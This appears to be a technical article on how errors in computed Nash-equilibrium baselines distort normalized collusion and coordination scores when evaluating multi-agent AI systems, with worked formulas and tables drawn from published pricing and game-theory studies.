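# Uncertainty from approximately computed reference equilibria in multi-agent AI evaluation

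## Scores measured against an equilibrium, and why the equilibrium is often approximate

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Researchers who test groups of AI agents often use it as a zero point. They let the agents set prices, share out tasks or choose between cooperating and defecting, and then compare the result with what self-interested players would obtain at equilibrium. They rescale the result so that 0 means equilibrium play and 1 means full collusion or full cooperation, depending on the test. The equilibrium used for this comparison is called the reference equilibrium, or baseline, and the rescaled result is called a normalized score.

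A formula gives the equilibrium baseline in some games, but in many others researchers can only approximate it. Any error in the approximation carries into every score measured against it.

### A small game and its equilibria

A game consists of players, each player's strategies, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) uses the standard example "Bach or Stravinsky". Two people each choose a concert without consulting the other. Both would rather go together than apart, but the row player prefers Bach and the column player Stravinsky. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

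| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A pure strategy picks one concert with certainty. A mixed strategy gives each concert a probability, and its support is the set of concerts with probability above zero. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other players' fixed strategies. If the column player goes to Bach, the row player's best response is Bach (a payoff of 3 rather than 0), and the column player's best response to Bach is also Bach (2 rather than 0). Both players going to Bach is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and both going to Stravinsky is one by the same reasoning.

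A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies. If the row player goes to Bach with probability 3/5, the column player expects 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from Bach and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from Stravinsky. If the column player goes to Bach with probability 2/5, the row player also expects 1.2 from each, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The payoff is poor because the players randomize independently and miss each other 52 per cent of the time.

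Regret measures how far a strategy profile (a list of one strategy per player) is from equilibrium. A player's regret is the most that the player could gain by changing strategy alone; Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this deviation gain. If both concertgoers toss a fair coin, each expects 1.25. The row player could get 1.5 by always going to Bach, and the column player could get 1.5 by always going to Stravinsky, so each has a regret of 0.25. An ε-equilibrium is a profile in which no player's regret exceeds ε. The two coin-tossers are in a 0.25-equilibrium, while an exact equilibrium has zero regret. A profile's exploitability is the largest regret of any player. Some authors use that word for the sum or the mean over players, so readers may need to convert figures from different papers before comparing them.

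### Why evaluators put zero at an equilibrium

A profit of 0.16 per period means little by itself. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that measurements without a reference point can mislead, and they suggest four reference points: a single agent's performance, a human team's performance, a theoretical optimum, and the system's own past record. Unlike these four, an equilibrium can in principle isolate what the agents achieve beyond plain self-interest, which is why it appeals to people who study collusion, conflict and miscoordination.

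Collusion is the clearest case. At the Nash price, no seller gains by changing its own price. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of all the sellers would charge. If sellers hold prices between the two, each is passing up a profitable price cut, and an evaluator wants to know how far prices have risen from the Nash price toward the monopoly price.

The usual example of conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. All the language models in the study defected every time when they played such games once, with no added mechanism to support cooperation. They would score 0 on a scale that sets the Nash equilibrium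 at zero, because their play is exactly what self-interest predicts, although the outcome is collectively bad.

A simple success rate doesn't show how bad each failure is. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, mostly of the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 generation, on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as an arms race over autonomous weapons, that have the structure of classic two-player games. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases. That figure counts mutual defection and a missed meeting at a concert hall as equal failures, although the missed meeting leaves both players worse off than they could expect to be at any equilibrium. A score that sets the Nash equilibrium payoff to zero gives mutual defection a 0 and the missed meeting a negative score.

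The pricing studies use the equilibrium of a single round of competition as their baseline. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) point out in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* that when the same sellers compete indefinitely, high prices can also be an equilibrium, because each seller expects the others to punish a price cut. A high score therefore shows a departure from one-round competition, but not that any seller acted against its own interest.

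### The collusion index

Economists who study pricing algorithms rescale profit as follows:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit at the Nash equilibrium and πᴹ the profit at the monopoly price. The denominator is the headroom, the distance between the baseline and the extreme that scores 1. Nash profit appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so an error in it affects both.

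Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, applied the index to markets of four sellers, each run by a language model that set a price in each of 200 periods. Nash profit was 0.0815 per firm and monopoly profit was 0.2011, which gives a headroom of 0.1196. A market with an average profit of 0.16 would score 0.66. Markets in which Claude Haiku 4.5 ran all four firms scored 0.79, and those with a DeepSeek model scored 0.24. Markets run by GPT-5 nano captured none of the extra profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and customers stopped buying. A profit-based index turns negative both when prices fall below the Nash level and when they rise far enough above the monopoly level, so Lee also reports a version based on prices.

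The price and profit versions of the index can give different scores for the same outcome. Under Lee's demand formula, four firms that all charge 1.50 score 0.23 on price and 0.33 on profit. Published work uses both versions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses an index of prices, and *Market Signal Injection* (2026) uses an index of profits over the final 50 rounds. Friedrich and colleagues compute a profit index for each seller and combine them with a mean that penalizes unequal gains. Two sellers who each score 0.1 get a joint score of 0.10, while two who score 0 and 0.2 get 0.05, although the plain average is the same. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check how each paper calculates them before considering the accuracy of the baseline.

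### The two-sided score

The collusion index has no natural floor. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, wanted a scale with a bottom as well as a top, because they were testing whether copies of the same model can coordinate without communicating, and such agents can do very badly. Their score divides by one range above the equilibrium and by another below it:

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a ≥ N

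s = (a − N) / (N − W) if a < N

Here a is the joint payoff the agents achieve, O and W are the best and worst joint payoffs in the table, and N is the joint payoff at the equilibrium. If a game has several symmetric equilibria (where the players use matching strategies), N is taken from the one with the lowest joint payoff. The paper's argument for a Nash baseline is that players at a mixed equilibrium randomize independently, as agents with no shared signal must. A score above 0 therefore needs an explanation other than independent randomization, such as identical models reasoning their way to the same choice.

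In Bach or Stravinsky, O = 5, W = 0, and the mixed equilibrium gives N = 2.4. Two agents score 1 if they meet at either concert and −1 if they miss each other. The coin-tossers have an expected joint payoff of 2.5, which gives them a score of 0.04.

Because the ranges differ, a unit of payoff can change the score more on one side of zero than on the other. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) applies the score to two robots that want the same goal square. Each separately names the robot that should have it. Both receive the same payoff, which is minus the number of steps until both have arrived, with penalties if their answers clash. In one example, the best payoff is −5, the worst is −11 and the equilibrium payoff is −8.75. If the robots agree on the less suitable robot, they get −8 and score 0.20. If both claim the goal, they get −10 and score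 −0.56. One step changes the score by 0.27 above the baseline and by 0.44 below it, so moving the baseline changes both the effect of each step and the payoff that scores zero.

Both formulas fail when the equilibrium is already the best joint outcome. In that case, N equals O and the upper branch divides by zero. In the robot experiments, the researchers left such conflicts out of the average score.

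### When the equilibrium has a formula

In the smallest games, a few inequalities between payoffs are enough to determine the equilibrium. A two-player, two-action game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player's payoff is highest for defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Any payoffs in that order make mutual defection the only equilibrium. Cobben and colleagues could therefore check their scenarios with a short program that tests the order of the payoffs, and 1,530 of the 1,535 passed.

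Somewhat larger tables can still be solved exactly, but they need an algorithm. For their games with up to ten actions per player, Sinishaw and colleagues searched every cell for pure equilibria and used the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player tables, to find mixed ones. Even with this method, the solution can be approximate. Tied payoffs can stall the algorithm, so in one set of team games they added small random amounts to the payoffs while solving, then evaluated the solution on the original payoffs.

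Continuous prices cannot be listed in a table, but the equilibrium can sometimes still be computed from a formula. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, assume that each seller's demand falls linearly with its own price and rises linearly with its rivals' prices. Every best response is then a linear function of the other prices, and the equilibrium is the solution of a set of linear equations. They show that it is unique as long as a seller's own price affects its demand more than all the rival prices together. For two identical sellers without costs, each facing a demand of 2.5 − p + 0.4r, where p is its own price and r its rival's, the best response is p = (2.5 + 0.4r) / 2. Setting r equal to p gives an equilibrium price of 1.5625, compared with 2.08 for the price that maximizes joint revenue.

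Most studies of language-model sellers use logit demand instead, in which a product's market share depends exponentially on its price. The monopoly price for two sellers then satisfies an equation with the price on both sides:

xᴹ = c + μ / (1 − 2s(xᴹ))

In this equation, c is the unit cost, μ reflects how different the products are, and s is each seller's market share at that price. The equation can't be rearranged into a simple expression for the price, but a computer can solve it to any precision needed (the price is 1.925 with the usual parameters). Lee's Nash price is also computed numerically. Such baselines are approximate only in a technical sense, and a programming mistake is a bigger worry than rounding.

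### When it does not

Equilibria are harder to compute for richer demand models such as nested logit, in which products fall into groups and customers switch more readily within a group than between groups. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, uses this model for markets of two language-model sellers and notes that numerical methods are typically the only feasible way to find its equilibrium.

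Friedrich and colleagues study sellers with a fixed supply and a sell-by date, such as airlines filling a plane. Once a seller can run out of stock, profit no longer varies smoothly with price, and the usual proofs of a unique equilibrium fail. The paper treats the selling season as a single move in which each seller fixes all its prices in advance, and solves that problem numerically. With 440 units per seller and period, its Nash price for two sellers is 1.693, compared with Lee's figure of about 1.47 for two sellers with the same costs and demand parameters but unlimited stock. The monopoly price stays near 1.925 either way, so the stock limit removes about half of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. If stock shrinks to the 365 units that each seller would sell at the monopoly price, the two prices coincide and the index is undefined because its denominator is zero.

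In games with hidden information, such as poker, the rules are fully known, but the game's size can make an equilibrium hard to compute. A pure strategy specifies an action for every situation that a player can tell apart. With only 20 such situations and two actions in each, a player has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, pure strategies, and the payoff table for two such players has about 1.1 trillion cells. Practical methods therefore work on the game tree, a branching diagram of successive moves, instead of writing out the table.

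Finally, there may be no written description of the payoffs. Wellman and colleagues review two decades of work on auctions, markets and other settings where the payoffs exist only as the output of a simulator. The analyst picks a limited set of strategies, runs them against each other in the simulator, and averages the results to estimate a payoff table, called an empirical game. Tests in which AI agents act in a complex software environment often have this form.

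| Game | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Small payoff table | Payoff inequalities, a search of every cell, or an exact solver such as Lemke–Howson |
| Continuous prices, linear demand | Linear equations |
| Continuous prices, other demand | Iterated best response: sellers move repeatedly to their best price until prices settle |
| Game tree with hidden information | Counterfactual regret minimization: repeated self-play that shifts probability towards actions that would have paid more |
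| Payoffs available only from a simulator | Empirical game: estimate a payoff table for selected strategies, then solve it |

### Five sources of error

A computed baseline can be wrong for five reasons:

- Payoff estimation: averages over a finite number of simulation runs differ from the true payoffs, and the largest such difference is the payoff error, τ.
- Missing strategies: the analysis covers only some of the possible strategies, and a player might gain by using one that it leaves out.
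- Solver residual: the solver stops while some regret remains in the game it is solving.
- Equilibrium selection: the game has several equilibria, and the researcher, or merely the solver's starting point, determines which one becomes the zero.
- Non-convergence: the solver cycles or reaches its iteration limit, and its last output may be nowhere near an equilibrium.

A baseline computed from a simulator can have all five problems. A price equilibrium computed from a known demand formula avoids payoff estimation error, and it also avoids missing strategies if the solver searches the whole range of prices. Equilibrium selection can cause trouble even in a very small game. Bach or Stravinsky has three equilibria, all of them exact. If the mixed equilibrium is the baseline, a score of zero corresponds to a joint payoff of 2.4, and two agents who choose the same concert score a perfect 1. If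 either pure equilibrium is the baseline, zero corresponds to a joint payoff of 5, which is also the best possible, so the same two agents' score is undefined.

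## How an error in the baseline changes the score

Evaluators should decide how accurate a score has to be before they run any solver. The same error can overturn one conclusion and leave another intact, and greater accuracy takes more computing time. Halving the error of a simulated average, for example, takes four times as many runs. GUM-6 (2020), a guide to measurement models from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), likewise lists the target uncertainty among the factors that determine how much approximation is appropriate.

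### The sensitivity formulas

Write the normalized score as

s = (x − b) / (m − b)

where x is the agents' outcome, b the baseline and m the extreme that scores 1. Differentiating with respect to b gives

∂s/∂b = [−(m − b) + (x − b)] / (m − b)² = −(m − x) / (m − b)² = −(1 − s) / (m − b)

The last step uses the fact that 1 − s equals (m − x) / (m − b). For the upper extreme, the result is

∂s/∂m = −(x − b) / (m − b)² = −s / (m − b)

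Both formulas divide by the headroom, m − b, so a given error changes the score more when headroom is small. As the score rises from 0 to 1, the effect of a baseline error falls from its maximum to zero, while the effect of an error in the upper extreme rises from zero to its maximum. At a score of 0.5, errors of the same size have equal effects.

The derivatives are approximations for small errors. The exact result is just as short. If the baseline is too high by δ, and e = δ / (m − b) is that error as a fraction of the headroom, the reported score s′ is

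s′ = (s − e) / (1 − e)

In Lee's four-seller market, the headroom is 0.2011 − 0.0815 = 0.1196. If the baseline is too high by 0.005, about 6 per cent of Nash profit, the derivative gives an estimated fall of 0.005 / 0.1196, or about 0.042, for a score of 0, and a quarter of that, about 0.010, for a score of 0.75. The exact falls are 0.044 and 0.011. The table applies the exact formulas to Lee's results for markets in which one model ran all four firms.

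| Market | Reported score | Baseline too high by 0.005 | Monopoly profit too high by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Exact equilibrium play | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

A given baseline error changes a negative score more than it changes a score of 0, because 1 − s is greater than 1 when s is negative. When s is above 1, the error moves the score in the opposite direction. For example, the GPT-5 nano markets score 1.78 on Lee's price index, and a Nash price that was too high would raise that score.

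In high-scoring markets, an accurate monopoly profit matters more than an accurate Nash profit. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the upper end of a normalized scale can be harder to determine than the lower end. In pricing games, the upper end is the monopoly profit, which is usually easier to determine than the Nash profit because the monopoly price maximizes a single function, while the Nash price requires every seller to respond optimally to all the others.

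The baseline b appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the score, so their errors are correlated. Treating those errors as independent when combining them by hand would overstate the effect of the baseline fivefold at a score of 0.75. In other formulas, the same mistake understates the uncertainty. In a chemical example from the OIML guide, the result is the ratio of a fitted line's intercept to its slope, and ignoring the correlation between the two gives an uncertainty of 0.9 milligrams per gram instead of the correct 1.2.

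### From a price error to a score error

Solvers for pricing games return a price, and the evaluator then computes the baseline profit from it. *Market Signal Injection* derives how fast the profit index changes near the Nash price when all n sellers move their prices together:

dΔ/dp = (n − 1)q² / [(1 − q)(πᴹ − πᴺ)]

Here q is each seller's market share at equilibrium. The slope is 3.67 per unit of price with two sellers and 2.40 with three. Lee's four sellers each have a share of 0.246, which gives a slope of about 2.0. An error of 0.01 in the Nash price therefore moves a score near zero by about 0.02 in Lee's market and almost 0.04 in the two-seller market.

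A small price error matters this much because it affects every seller's Nash price at once. Profit is flat at the top of each seller's own profit curve, so a small error in that seller's price alone would barely change its profit. But if all the prices in the calculation are slightly too high, each seller gains customers from its rivals' higher prices, and the computed baseline profit is too high as well.

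An index based on prices is less sensitive to an error in the baseline. The gap between Lee's Nash price of 1.331 and monopoly price of 2.054 is 0.723, so an error of 0.01 in the Nash price changes a price score of 0 by 0.014.

### Why the region near zero is delicate

Baseline error has nearly its full effect on scores close to zero, which is where evaluators judge whether there is any collusion at all. For Lee's DeepSeek markets, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.03 to 0.45, but it reflects variation between runs and treats the baseline as exact. A score of 0.03 corresponds to a profit only 0.0036 above Nash. If the true Nash profit were 0.0851 rather than 0.0815, the lower end of the interval would be zero. An error of 0.015 in the Nash price would be enough to cause this. Such an error is unlikely in Lee's study, where the demand formula is known, but it would not be unusual in a baseline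 estimated from simulations.

An error in the baseline can also change how a run is classified when the categories are defined by score cut-offs. Lee classifies a run as near-Nash if its score is at most 0.15 and its price is in the normal range. If the baseline were 0.005 too high, runs whose correct scores are between 0.15 and 0.186 would move from "partial collusion" to "near-Nash", even though the sellers' behavior hadn't changed.

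Such classifications could come to have legal consequences. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes that, before AI agents make market decisions, they pass a behavioural test that requires rational pricing near the Nash equilibrium. In the paper's two-seller experiments, DeepSeek-based agents scored 0.442 when told only to maximize profit. When the researchers altered the model's internal activations to steer it towards competition, the score fell to 0.013, with a 95 per cent margin of 0.042. An error of 0.0035 in the Nash price would change that score by the same 0.013.

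The paper lists the Nash benchmark as 0.000 ± 0.000, which is reasonable for an equilibrium solved from a known demand formula. The paper also acknowledges that demand functions in real markets are unknown, which rules out measuring excess profits directly. To test agents under a particular market's conditions, a certifier would have to estimate its demand, and the estimation error would carry over into both the Nash and monopoly benchmarks.

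### Working back to the accuracy needed

The formula can be turned around. To keep the error in the score below t, the baseline error must stay below roughly

δ = t(m − b) / (1 − s)

The exact limit for a baseline that is too high is slightly stricter: t(m − b) / (1 − s + t). For Lee's market it gives these tolerances in profit per firm:

| Largest acceptable score error | If the score is 0 | If the score is 0.5 | If the score is 0.75 |
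|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0012 | 0.0023 | 0.0046 |
| 0.02 | 0.0023 | 0.0046 | 0.0089 |
| 0.05 | 0.0057 | 0.0109 | 0.0199 |

Nobody knows the score before the experiment, so the column for 0 is the safe choice. If the agents may do much worse than equilibrium, the tolerance has to be even tighter, at about half the value for 0 when the score is −1.

The choice of t should depend on the decision the score will inform. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a score of 0.05 from a score of 0 and is willing to let error in the baseline shift the score by up to a fifth of that difference. Then t is 0.01, and Nash profit must be accurate to within 0.0012, or about 1.5 per cent. This requires the solver to come within about 0.005 of the true Nash price. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a market is closer to monopoly than to competition can accept an error several times larger.

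### Small headroom

An error in the baseline that is negligible in one market can dominate the score in another with less headroom, the distance between the equilibrium and the extreme. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compared two prompts for the sellers under several interventions. When a regulator deducted expected damages from the profits of sellers who priced above the Nash level, average prices under the two prompts differed by 0.076 and scores by 0.171. When a third seller with random prices entered the market, average prices differed by only 0.035 but scores by 0.204, because the third seller had reduced the headroom from 0.452 to about 0.17.

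The headroom in the market with the entrant is so small that even rounding the Nash price noticeably changes the score. The paper gives this price as about 1.38, but its reported scores imply a value close to 1.388. Recalculating the first prompt's score from the rounded price gives about −0.31 instead of the published −0.367. An error of the same size in the two-seller market would change the regulated sellers' score of 0.080 by only 0.016.

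Lee's welfare figures show how strongly the denominator can affect a normalized score. Lee normalizes consumer surplus (the benefit to buyers beyond what they pay) and total surplus (which adds the firms' profits) so that 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 is the Nash outcome. The GPT-5 nano markets score −0.11 for consumer surplus and −3.42 for total surplus. The denominator is the gap between the monopoly and Nash values, which is 0.66 for consumer surplus but only about 0.18 for total surplus, because most of what buyers lose under monopoly goes to the firms. Changing the monopoly value by 0.01 would change the consumer-surplus score by 0.017 and the total-surplus score by 0.24.

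Capping the scores is a common defence. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that tune the settings of machine-learning models, uses the same formula but limits each task's score to between −1 and 1, so that tasks with a small gap between baseline and target have less influence. This cap would turn −3.42 into −1, but it would not correct a wrong score that is already within the range, such as 0.3.

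### The two-sided score

The two-sided score of Sinishaw and colleagues has a different denominator on each side of the equilibrium payoff N, so its sensitivity to the baseline has two branches (O and W are the best and worst joint payoffs):

∂s/∂N = −(1 − s) / (O − N) above the baseline

∂s/∂N = −(1 + s) / (N − W) below the baseline

An error in the baseline has no effect on scores of 1 or −1 and has its greatest effect at zero, where the slope jumps unless N lies exactly halfway between O and W. Both derivatives are negative, so raising the baseline lowers every score between −1 and 1, and the score of an outcome close to equilibrium can change sign. The coin-tossers in Bach or Stravinsky, with a joint payoff of 2.5, score 0.04 against the correct baseline of 2.4. If a solver returned 2.6 instead, they would score −0.04, and an evaluator would report that they had done worse than equilibrium.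 The error would not change the score of 1 for pairs who always meet or −1 for pairs who always miss each other.

The upper branch is undefined when the equilibrium is already the best joint outcome. Sinishaw and colleagues also exclude games in which every combination of actions gives the same joint payoff, because they have no headroom in either direction. Such games are easy to spot with an exact baseline, but an approximate one can hide them. Suppose the reference equilibrium in Bach or Stravinsky is for both players to go to Bach, with a joint payoff of 5, but the solver returns 4.98. The formula now produces scores, but the whole upper half of the scale measures solver error. Agents who miss each other once in 500 attempts average 4.99 and score 0.5, while agents who miss once in 250 score 0. If the solver returns 5.02 instead, even perfect coordination gets a slightly negative score.

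The headroom has to be large compared with the baseline error, so checking that the denominator is positive isn't enough. If the baseline may be wrong by 0.02, the headroom must be at least 0.42 to keep the score error below 0.05. Results for games with less headroom are better reported as raw payoffs.

### Errors that all models share

Every model tested in the same game is scored against the same baseline, so they all share its error. In the exact formula, s′ rises with s as long as the computed baseline stays below the upper extreme, so the models keep their order. Lee's four models rank the same with a baseline of 0.0865 as with the original 0.0815. The gaps between their scores are multiplied by 1 / (1 − e), which widens them by about 4 per cent here. Ratios between scores are less reliable. The Claude markets captured 3.3 times as much of the available extra profit as the DeepSeek markets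 with the original baseline, and would appear to capture 3.8 times as much with the higher one.

An error in the baseline can change how two-sided scores rank pairs of agents with equal average payoffs if the evaluator scores each trial separately and then averages. Suppose the best joint payoff is 10 and the worst is 0. One pair earns 5 every time, while another earns 10 in half the trials and 0 in the rest. The second pair's average score is 0 whatever the baseline. The first pair scores 0.17 with a baseline of 4 and −0.17 with a baseline of 6, so the order reverses within a single game. Averaging the payoffs before normalizing avoids this by giving both pairs the same score, as they should have. Sinishaw and colleagues ask each model for probabilities over its actions and score the expected payoff, which removes the random variation from sampling individual actions.

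Running more trials doesn't reduce a shared error. The interval for Lee's DeepSeek markets extends 0.21 either side of the mean after 20 runs. With 2,000 runs it would shrink to about 0.02, but a baseline wrong by 0.005 would still shift the score by about 0.03. The interval would then be narrow and in the wrong place. (A later section deals with building intervals that include the baseline's error.)

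Baseline errors can also change rankings when the conditions being compared have different baselines. In *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025) compared simulated markets with and without inflation. Inflation shifted and rescaled the usual collusion index, as a baseline error does, because the Nash and monopoly benchmarks didn't grow in step with costs. They therefore built a corrected index, which averaged 0.275 without inflation and 0.316 with it. A baseline set too low by 6 per cent of the headroom, in the inflation markets alone, could produce all of that difference.

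Averages over several games are vulnerable in the same way. Suppose model X scores 0.50 in each of two games, while model Y scores 0.62 and 0.40. In the second game the true baseline is 0 and the optimum is 1, but the solver returns a baseline of 0.3.

| | Game 1 | Game 2, correct baseline | Mean | Game 2, baseline of 0.3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.286 | 0.393 |
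| Y | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.143 | 0.381 |

X overtakes Y, although neither the models' behaviour nor their order within each game has changed. The smaller denominator increases X's lead in the second game from 0.10 to 0.143, which exceeds Y's lead of 0.12 in the first. X would overtake Y whenever the second game's baseline was too high by more than a sixth of the headroom.

*What are the best systems?* (2022) studied this kind of distortion by multiplying the scores on one task by a constant. Even a factor of 2 badly disrupted a ranking based on means, while a ranking that used only the order of the systems on each task didn't change. In a game with an equilibrium baseline, a factor of 2 corresponds to a baseline too high by half the headroom. Ranking by order, however, discards the size of each lead, so X and Y, which win one game each, would tie.

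The geometric mean is the traditional way to average normalized results, and *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommends it. It is of little use here because these scores can be zero or negative, and because a baseline error shifts the scores as well as rescaling them.

Adding games can reduce the effect of baseline errors on the average score, which adding trials can't do, provided the errors are independent and so partly cancel. They won't cancel if the solver's errors always go in the same direction, or if a few games dominate the average. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found an extreme case in a 498-task benchmark that combines results with a harmonic mean, where the ten worst tasks for each set of submitted solutions carried between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of the weight. A plain mean of normalized scores is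 less uneven, but one unit of payoff still counts ten times as much in a game with a headroom of 0.1 as in a game with a headroom of 1. If all the baselines are equally uncertain in payoff terms, extra solver time is most useful for the games with the least headroom.

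## What a small ε does and does not guarantee

The tolerances in the previous section concern payoffs, but solvers usually report ε, the most that any player could gain by changing only their own strategy. A small ε means that no player can gain much this way, but the computed payoff may still be far from the payoff at a true equilibrium, and a score depends on that distance.

Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, distinguish between almost satisfying the equilibrium conditions and being near an actual equilibrium. They compare an ε-equilibrium to a physical system that is only slightly off balance but may be far from its resting point. A small regret therefore doesn't prove that the computed strategies are close to an equilibrium. However, strategies that are close enough to an equilibrium always have small regret. For two-player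 games with payoffs between 0 and 1, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, in *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, show that shifting at most a fraction α of each player's probability away from an equilibrium creates a regret of at most 3α. A large regret therefore proves that the computed strategies are far from every equilibrium.

### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, ε does limit the payoff error. Let u be the row player's payoff and v the value of the game: the row player can guarantee at least v, and the column player can hold the row player to at most v. If (x, y) is an ε-equilibrium, then:

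1. The row player's best response to y earns at least v, and it improves on x by at most ε, so u(x, y) ≥ v − ε.
2. The column player's best response to x holds the row player to at most v, and it improves on y by at most ε, so u(x, y) ≤ v + ε.
3. The computed payoff is therefore within ε of v.

Every exact equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same value v, so it doesn't matter which one the solver approximates. An evaluator who scores one player's winnings at two-player poker can treat ε as a limit on the baseline's error.

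Tests of collusion and cooperation can't use this guarantee because they usually score the joint payoff, which is constant in a zero-sum game and so can't be improved. The guarantee also fails with three players, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two's total. Adding this player changes nobody's regret.

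Only the first step of the proof carries over to games that aren't zero-sum. Each player still gets at least the payoff it could guarantee by itself, minus ε. There is no matching upper limit, because the other players may have no incentive to keep its payoff down.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation

The following game shows how far the payoff can be from equilibrium:

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
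|---|---|---|
| Row: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 3.05 |
| Row: defect | 3.05, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in any prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and here it gives each player a payoff of 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and a player would gain only 0.05 by switching to defection while the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation is a 0.05-equilibrium.

If a solver returns mutual cooperation as the baseline, the computed baseline equals the best joint payoff of 6, which leaves no headroom and makes the score undefined. With the correct baseline of 2, two agents who always cooperate score 1.

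The 0.05-equilibria of this game form two separate groups. If both players cooperate with probability c, each has a regret of c(1 − 0.95c), which is at most 0.05 only when c is below about 0.053 or exactly 1. The first group is close to mutual defection, and each player gets between 1 and 1.06 when both use the same c. The second is mutual cooperation, where each gets 3. A solver that stops once regret is at most 0.05 may end in either group, depending on where it starts. Reducing the tolerance to 0.049 removes mutual cooperation and leaves only profiles close to mutual defection.

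That tolerance works only for this game. If the temptation to defect were 0.001, mutual cooperation would be a 0.001-equilibrium. However small a tolerance the evaluator chooses, some prisoner's dilemma has a smaller temptation.

### Collusion as an ε-equilibrium

Repetition can make the temptation to cheat on a cartel small even when cheating once is very profitable. Suppose firms sell in the same market for a known number of periods. Nobody can punish cheating in the last period, so the firms compete then. That leaves them no reason to collude in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A cartel therefore can't survive if firms optimize exactly and believe only threats their rivals would carry out.

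Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, studied firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, as in Cournot's model of competition, and are satisfied with getting close to their best response. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time.

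The reason is that cheating brings only a brief gain. Suppose the firms keep to the cartel until someone cheats, and compete from then on. A firm does best to cheat in the cartel's last period, which earns it one period of extra profit. Averaged over the industry's whole life, that gain falls below any fixed ε if the industry lasts long enough.

In Lee's market, if three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can undercut them and raise its profit for one period from 0.201 to about 0.355. Over the game's 200 periods, this gain of 0.154 averages 0.0008 per period, less than 1 per cent of the headroom. Monopoly pricing in every period, backed by the threat of a return to the Nash price, is therefore a 0.0008-equilibrium of the 200-period game. A solver run on the whole game with a tolerance of 0.001 could return the monopoly outcome as its equilibrium, and the evaluation would then use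 full collusion as its zero point.

The pricing studies avoid this problem because their baseline is the equilibrium of a single round. But Radner's result shows that, with a score of 1, each seller may be giving up less than 0.001 per period compared with the most it could earn by changing only its own strategy.

Radner also found that when there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, all the ε-equilibria are close to the competitive outcome. A market with linear demand and no costs shows why the number of firms matters. With two firms, each gets 50 per cent of the cartel's profit, and a firm that cheats can get the equivalent of 56 per cent for one period. With ten firms, each gets 10 per cent and a firm that cheats can get 30 per cent, which triples its profit.

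A stricter definition of ε can rule out some of these collusive profiles. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) requires each player's actions to be within ε of a best response after every history, and evaluates the gain at the moment of deviation. In Lee's market, the last-period gain then counts as 0.154 instead of 0.0008. The stricter definition doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma above, where the gain evaluated this way is still only 0.05.

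### Finding a point near an exact equilibrium

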